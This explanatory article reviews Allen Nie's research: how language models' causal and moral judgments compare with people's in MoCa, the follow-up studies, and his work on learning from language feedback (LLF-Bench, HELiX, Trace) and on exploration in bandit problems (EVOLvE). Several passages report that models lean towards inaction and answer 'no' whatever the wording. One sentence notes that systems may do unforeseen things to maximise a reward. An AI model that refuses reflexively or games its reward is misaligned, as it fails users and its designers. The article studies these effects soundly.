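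Both people and GPT-4 were more likely to say that the agent intended the harm when it was a means to an end and when it was avoidable. None of the three factors had a clear effect on people's permissibility ratings. GPT-4's ratings were inconsistent, and Claude-2's showed no clear pattern. The researchers suspect that differences in the severity of the harm obscured the factors' effects. One scenario involves killing a child and another involves demolishing a historical building, and severity strongly predicted people's permissibility ratings. After Fränken and colleagues adjusted for severity, they found that people rated inevitable harm as slightly more acceptable than avoidable harm.

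In the 2024 version of the project, people and both models rated harm as less permissible when it was a means and when it was avoidable, as expected. This supports MoCa's result on inevitable harm but goes against its finding that no model's judgments depended on whether harm was a means or a side effect. The 2023 intention ratings also go against that finding. They came from the same June 2023 version of GPT-4 that Nie's team had tested, so that model could evidently distinguish a means from a side effect. MoCa's stories were probably too few and too mixed to show this.

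Findings on personal force also differ. MoCa found the human pattern only in GPT3.5-turbo and GPT-4. *A moral Turing test* (2026) reports it in GPT3.5-davinci-v2 and v3 as well, using dilemmas by Greene and colleagues that psychologists divide into "personal" and "impersonal". The two results may be compatible, because personal and impersonal dilemmas differ in more than physical force.

Later research has given stronger support to the passive stance that Nie's team noticed. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 dilemmas to 285 Americans and to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The models favored inaction more strongly than people did in the moral dilemmas. In dilemmas between self-interest and the common good, they were more altruistic than people, much as GPT-4 leaned towards benefiting others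 in MoCa.

Cheung and colleagues also found that most of the models tended to say "no" whichever way the question was worded. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a roommate who has a serious problem while you are on an important call. A model may say "no" when you ask whether to leave the call and help, and also "no" when you ask whether to stay on it. According to 404 Media, the average gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the four models.

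MoCa's moral stories usually ask about an action in one direction only, so a general lean towards "no" would look just like reluctance to act. This lean would lower the models' agreement with people without necessarily changing their AMCEs, which depend on differences between stories. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning and concluded that both biases probably come from the training that turns a model into a chatbot. That fits the changes Nie's team saw between GPT3.5-davinci-v2 and v3.

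Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) repeated eight psychology experiments on moral and legal judgment with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. How well the models matched people varied by experiment, and the models tended to exaggerate effects that exist in people, partly because their answers varied less. GPT3.5-davinci-v3's strong lean towards abnormal events in MoCa may be an example of this exaggeration.

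*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2025) later ran the Moral Machine experiment on 52 language models. The judgments of proprietary models and of open models with more than 10 billion parameters were fairly close to people's, but updates did not always bring a model closer. These results give more support than MoCa's factor results to the idea that larger models judge more like people, although the Moral Machine varies who is at risk and doesn't test MoCa's five moral factors.

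Random factors don't remove every problem, either. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' choices. They argue that earlier conclusions about models' moral judgments don't hold. MoCa's yes/no questions avoid this labeling problem, but the bias towards "no" can affect the answers.

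All of these experiments concern moral or legal judgment, and none of them settles whether MoCa's findings on causal selection hold. The preference for inaction in Cheung and colleagues' study is about what someone should do, whereas MoCa's causal stories are about whether an action or omission caused something. GPT3.5-davinci-v3's odd lean towards statistical norms is especially hard to follow up because OpenAI retired the model in January 2024. To look for it in current models, researchers would need pairs of stories that differ only in whether the event breaks a rule or a habit.

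## What the authors concluded about alignment, and Nie's research on feedback and exploration

MoCa uses "alignment" to mean how closely a model's judgments resemble people's. This is narrower than the usual sense in AI safety, where an aligned system pursues the goals its designers or users intend. A model could judge exactly like the average person and still do harm. The paper's six authors (Nie, Yuhui Zhang, Atharva Amdekar, Chris Piech, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Tobias Gerstenberg) are careful not to claim much for a high score.

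### Lessons from the scores and tendencies

The main lesson Nie and colleagues draw is that agreement scores reduce very complicated systems to a single number and hide how those systems judge. For example, GPT3.5-davinci-v3 had the highest causal AUC in the study, 0.67, so it was the best at telling the clear "yes" stories from the clear "no" ones. But it leaned towards violations of statistical norms, while people lean towards violations of prescriptive ones, and the score doesn't reflect that difference.

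They also conclude that similar training doesn't guarantee similar tendencies. Anthropic and OpenAI both used RLHF, but Claude-v1 and GPT3.5-turbo leaned in opposite directions on norm type and on who benefits. This may be because each company chooses its own raters and instructions. You can therefore infer little from a developer's use of RLHF about how its model will weigh a broken rule against a departure from habit.

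The authors' explanations of particular tendencies are less convincing. They suggest that Claude-v1, GPT3.5-turbo and GPT-4 may have stuck to fixed moral principles because of an "AI constitution", a written list of principles that Anthropic uses in training. That explanation fits Claude-v1 at best, since OpenAI made the other two models.

Larger models generally agreed with people more, but their tendencies did not consistently become more humanlike. The authors speculate that this may be a case of inverse scaling, in which models get worse at something as they grow, but their results don't establish this. Small models were closer to people on who benefits but not on personal force, and with so few stories the pattern is probably noisy.

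### Acting and judging

The authors' idea that training on human preferences makes models more altruistic than people draws on work by Kallioinen and colleagues (2019), who found that what people tend to do in dilemmas about self-driving cars differs sharply from what they want others to do. In RLHF, raters judge the model's answers rather than their own, so they may well reward the altruism they would like to see in others.

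This matters when models stand in for people, as they already did in 2023 in psychology experiments and data labelling. Suppose a researcher asks a model how many people would return a lost wallet. A model trained on human preferences may give a number closer to how many people approve of returning it than to how many would return it. MoCa can't show how large this error would be, because none of its participants had to act. A proper test would record what a group of people do and what they approve of, then check which the model predicts better.

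The authors also don't regard every difference from people as a defect. They write that because models are "lifeless systems", we may want them to put others first. That seems right for an assistant, since there is little reason for it to copy human selfishness. But a model simulating a participant in an experiment has to copy it, or the results will be wrong.

### Whether models should match people

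The paper's acknowledgments credit Lucy Li, who is not one of the six authors, with writing its ethics section. The section argues that moral judgments appear in many kinds of generated text, even when nobody asked for one. It also argues that no model can be neutral, because models reflect their data and the people who build them, and that skill at moral reasoning doesn't make a system behave well, "as many humans themselves have demonstrated".

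In the same section, Nie and his co-authors doubt that agreement with people is the right goal, because human moral intuitions have well-documented biases. They cite Jennifer Eberhardt's book on racial prejudice as a source. They want researchers to use the moral stories to study the factors behind a judgment, not as "a flat benchmark to beat". The paper's data sheet adds that MoCa is "not a certification task" because a high score would show only that a model resembles people in a few narrow respects. Other researchers have since put the causal stories into a benchmark.

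Still, the ethics section ends by calling the effort to get "more human-aligned judgments" from models a small step in a promising direction. The paper does not fully reconcile this with its doubts. Nie lists "AI/Human Alignment through Statistics and Cognitive Science" among his research interests, but the paper's cautions come from the whole team and from Li, so they are not evidence of Nie's own position.

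MoCa includes a small test of Delphi, a model that Jiang and colleagues (2021) built to give moral verdicts. They trained it on people's judgments, mostly of everyday situations, and it rates actions as good, bad or discretionary. The MoCa team counted these ratings as yes, no and ambiguous. Delphi agreed with people on 14 of the 62 moral stories (22.6%), compared with the 37.1% it would have got by always answering "yes". The conversion of ratings may partly explain the low score, since an act can be permissible without being good. But the result suggests that learning from many easy human judgments prepares a model poorly for hard ones.

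One objection is that MoCa represents human judgment by the average answer of 25 US or UK residents per story, which leaves open whose judgment a model ought to match. The Moral Machine experiment, which recruited worldwide, found that moral preferences differ between groups of countries, and people within one country disagree too.

Nie and colleagues concede most of this in an appendix. They suggest that different prompts might suit different groups, and say they ultimately want to capture this variation but leave it for future work. That work will need new data because the team recorded only yes/no answers and no personal details. Nobody can use the MoCa responses to compare, say, religious and secular participants.

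One response is to model several sets of values instead of one average. In *Research Statement*, Jiang treats "Modeling Human Morality and Pluralistic Values" as part of the foundation of alignment. This approach helps describe disagreement, but it doesn't settle what a model should say when a user wants a single answer and different groups give different ones.

Better sampling wouldn't make perfect agreement with people the ideal, even for someone who thinks human judgment is the best guide available. In the study by Cheung and colleagues, even people's choices depended slightly on whether expressing them meant answering "yes" or "no". A model that matched people perfectly would share this bias, which hardly anyone would defend on reflection. The case for matching people is stronger on causal questions, where a model that uses "cause" differently from its readers will mislead them.

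### Learning from comments

Most of Nie's other research is about how a system improves at a task. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system tries something and receives a number as its reward. It can tell from a low number that the attempt was bad, but not why. People usually teach each other with comments, which language models can read.

*LLF-Bench* (Cheng, Kolobov and colleagues, 2023) introduced a set of tasks for testing whether models can learn this way. Its five authors, including Nie, contributed equally. They were motivated partly by a familiar alignment problem, that designers often can't foresee what a system will do to maximise a reward, even if each individual reward looks sensible.

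LLF-Bench has eight groups of tasks, including writing poems, recommending films, parking a car and controlling a robot arm. The model gets up to five types of feedback but never sees its numerical reward, which the benchmark uses only for scoring. The feedback messages below are invented examples for a task in which the model searches a building for treasure.

| Type of feedback | Example |
|---|---|
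| Current performance | "You haven't found the treasure yet." |
| Why a past action was good | "Going north was right, because it took you closer." |
| Why a past action was bad | "Going west was a mistake, because it took you further away." |
| What to do next | "Take the east door." |
| What to avoid next | "Don't take the south door." |

The benchmark can choose at random among roughly 4 to 20 paraphrases of each message, so that developers can't tune a prompt to one exact wording. In some tasks it also changes hidden details, such as which rooms connect. All the feedback comes from software, which in some tasks works from a known best solution, whereas real users are often vague and sometimes wrong.

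During an internship at Microsoft Research in 2023, Nie worked on the related question of what feedback must contain for a model to improve. In *The Importance of Directional Feedback for LLM-based Optimizers*, Nie, Kolobov and colleagues (2024) describe "This coffee is too hot for me" as directional feedback because it indicates which way to change the temperature. "The temperature is not quite right" is useful but non-directional, because it identifies the temperature as the problem, rather than the sweetness or the roast, but not whether the next cup should be hotter or cooler.

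The researchers compared directional and non-directional feedback on four mathematical functions. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had ten attempts to find the two input numbers that gave the lowest output. Directional feedback came from the function's gradient, which shows how the output changes as each input changes. Non-directional feedback indicated which input to change, but not whether to raise or lower it. The researchers avoided functions with their minimum at (0, 0) because the models tended to guess that point straight away.

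GPT-4 could make some progress from its past attempts alone, while GPT-3.5 often failed. Both did better with feedback, and with directional feedback their final answers were about as good as those of gradient descent, a standard numerical method. When directional feedback wasn't available, the model could be called a second time to suggest a direction based on the earlier attempts. This worked less well than real directional feedback but clearly better than no feedback.

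The team then had one model write instructions for another, which had to produce poems with a fixed number of syllables per line. Their program kept a new instruction only if the resulting poems scored at least as well as before. This made progress steadier than with Reflexion, an earlier method that has the model reflect on its mistakes but doesn't reject changes that make things worse.

### How much a comment is worth

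Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) expressed the intuition about informative feedback mathematically in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, which appeared at ICML in 2026. They treat learning as the elimination of hypotheses, which are possible descriptions of how the task works. If you bet on heads and hear that you guessed right, you can discard the hypothesis that the coin always lands tails, but you can't yet tell a fair coin from a slightly biased one.

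The researchers measure a task's difficulty by its transfer eluder dimension, which is roughly the length of the longest series of attempts in which the learner can still learn something from each one. More exactly, before each attempt there must be two hypotheses that both fit the feedback so far but predict clearly different rewards for that attempt.

The table covers a problem with *L* steps and *S* options for each step, only one of which is right. Its last column uses 5 steps and 10 options and ignores constant factors.

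| Feedback after each attempt | Difficulty grows like | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | *S* to the power *L* | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | *S* × *L* | 50 |
| The correct version of that step | *L* | 5 |
| The full solution | constant | 1 |

Their algorithm, HELiX, has a guaranteed limit on regret, the total reward lost by not choosing the best action every time. Over *T* attempts, regret grows no faster than about *T* to the power ¾, multiplied by the square root of the difficulty. The average loss per attempt therefore shrinks towards zero, even though the algorithm never receives a reward.

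The guarantee depends on strong assumptions: the true description is among the hypotheses, the learner can tell when a hypothesis conflicts with a comment, and the feedback isn't systematically misleading. A language model that misreads a comment violates the second assumption. In tests on the games Battleship and Minesweeper, the practical version of HELiX beat ordinary step-by-step prompting, a result Xu and colleagues describe as preliminary evidence.

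*Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) addresses the misreading problem. Its method, TRACE, is separate from Nie's Trace, described below. TRACE tests whatever it extracts from a comment before relying on it. In a film recommendation task, it succeeded 73% of the time with up to 20 attempts and 86% with up to 60, compared with 42% and 48% for the best competing prompting method. It also handled misread comments better than a method that simply accumulates comments, as long as it could reliably detect false readings.

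### Passing feedback back through a program

Comments are harder to use when the output comes from a program with many steps, because the faulty step may be far from the visible mistake. Neural networks solve this with backpropagation, which works backwards from an error and calculates how each internal number contributed to it. But backpropagation needs smooth mathematical functions, and you can't differentiate a prompt or a piece of Python code.

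Cheng, Nie and Swaminathan (2024), in *Trace is the Next AutoDiff*, propose a substitute. Their software library, Trace, records each step as a program runs, including the intermediate results and which steps used them. It then picks out the part of the record that connects the adjustable pieces to the output. A language model receives that part along with the feedback and suggests changes.

In a small example from the paper, the adjustable number *x* is −1, and a step described as "negative scaling" turns it into 2. The program adds 1 to get 3, then multiplies 2 by 3 to get 6. The feedback is "Output should be larger." A model that sees only −1, 6 and the feedback can't know which way to move *x*, but with the record of these steps it can work out that a more negative *x* makes every later number bigger.

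In a more ambitious example, a developer writes two nearly empty functions for playing Battleship, one to analyse the board and one to choose a target. Trace runs the game, reports hits, misses and program errors, and uses GPT-4 to rewrite both functions. The code's strategies gradually improved and also worked on new boards.

The researchers also used Trace to improve a question-answering program on the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, including causal judgement. They started from a program written in DSPy, a framework for building such programs, and compared the result with that of DSPy's own optimizer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

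| Version | Without step-by-step reasoning | With step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Original program | 41.6 | 70.4 |
| DSPy's optimizer | 55.3 | 71.6 |
| Trace | 59.5 | 78.6 |

With step-by-step reasoning, most of Trace's gain over DSPy's optimizer came from algorithmic tasks, where accuracy rose from 70.0% to 80.6%, compared with a rise of only about two points on language tasks. The comparison somewhat favors Trace, because it could change the prompt and two pieces of code, including the one that extracts the final answer, while DSPy's optimizer could change only the prompt. Answers also had to be in the right format, so some of the improvement may have come from better extraction.

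A robot-control experiment gives cleaner evidence that the record itself matters. When the team hid the record from the model and changed nothing else, performance dropped sharply and became less stable. But the record makes prompts longer, and a large program may produce one too long for a model to handle.

Nie has continued to work on this kind of optimization. His recent papers listed on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and research, include *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* and *AccelOpt*, which applies self-improving language model agents to kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips.

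### Trying uncertain options

A learner that always repeats its best choice so far may never find a better one. Exploration means risking a short-term loss to learn more. The simplest setting for studying it is a bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), in which each option has an unknown average payoff.

Nie, Su and colleagues (2024), in *EVOLvE*, described such problems to language models in words. In one version, the model runs a clothing shop and repeatedly recommends one of 5 or 20 items, such as "Midnight Mirage Mittens". In the easy setting, the best item earns a reward 75% of the time and the others 25%. In the hard setting, the figures are 60% and 40%. In a second version, the model recommends films to individual users, so the best choice depends on the user.

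The researchers compared the models with Upper Confidence Bound (UCB), a classic algorithm that gives each option a bonus for uncertainty. In the shop version, it chooses the option with the highest value of

average reward so far + α √(log *t* / *n*),

where *t* is the number of rounds so far, *n* is how often it has tried the option, and α sets how adventurous it is. Suppose α is 1 and 100 rounds have passed. An item with an average of 0.6 after 80 tries scores about 0.84. One with an average of 0.5 after only 4 tries scores about 1.57, so UCB tries that one next.

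The table shows win rates for two Google models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. A system's win rate is the share of its comparisons with other models and methods in which it earned significantly more reward.

| Help given to the model | Flash, shop | Pro, shop | Flash, films | Pro, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of past choices and rewards | 27.7% | 45.5% | 0.0% | 7.1% |
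| Average reward and number of tries per option | 34.8% | 60.0% | – | – |
| UCB's estimate and bonus per option | 32.2% | 59.6% | 46.4% | 64.3% |
| Fine-tuning on UCB's choices (best version) | 65.6% | – | 89.3% | – |

UCB itself had a win rate of 90.6% in the shop version, and its counterpart for personal recommendations had 96.4%. The counterpart had a slight advantage because it assumes that rewards are linear, and the researchers generated the film ratings with a linear formula.

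Pro's 59.6% is perhaps the most informative result, because Pro fell far short of UCB even when it was given UCB's two numbers for each option and only had to add them and pick the largest total. Fine-tuning worked better and let the smaller Flash overtake Pro in both versions.

Flash also barely improved with experience. In the shop problems with yes/no rewards, UCB had chosen the best item 32.7% of the time after 100 rounds and 65.0% after 1,000. Flash, given each item's average reward and number of tries, went from 9.3% to 10.7%. Random choice would average 12.5% if half of the problems had 5 items and half had 20, so Flash did no better than chance.

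Fine-tuning carried over to harder problems. After training on UCB's choices in easy problems with 5 items, Flash had a win rate of 48.4% on hard problems with 20 items, using only the list of past choices and rewards. The untrained model's win rate was 34.0%, even though it had the averages and numbers of tries.
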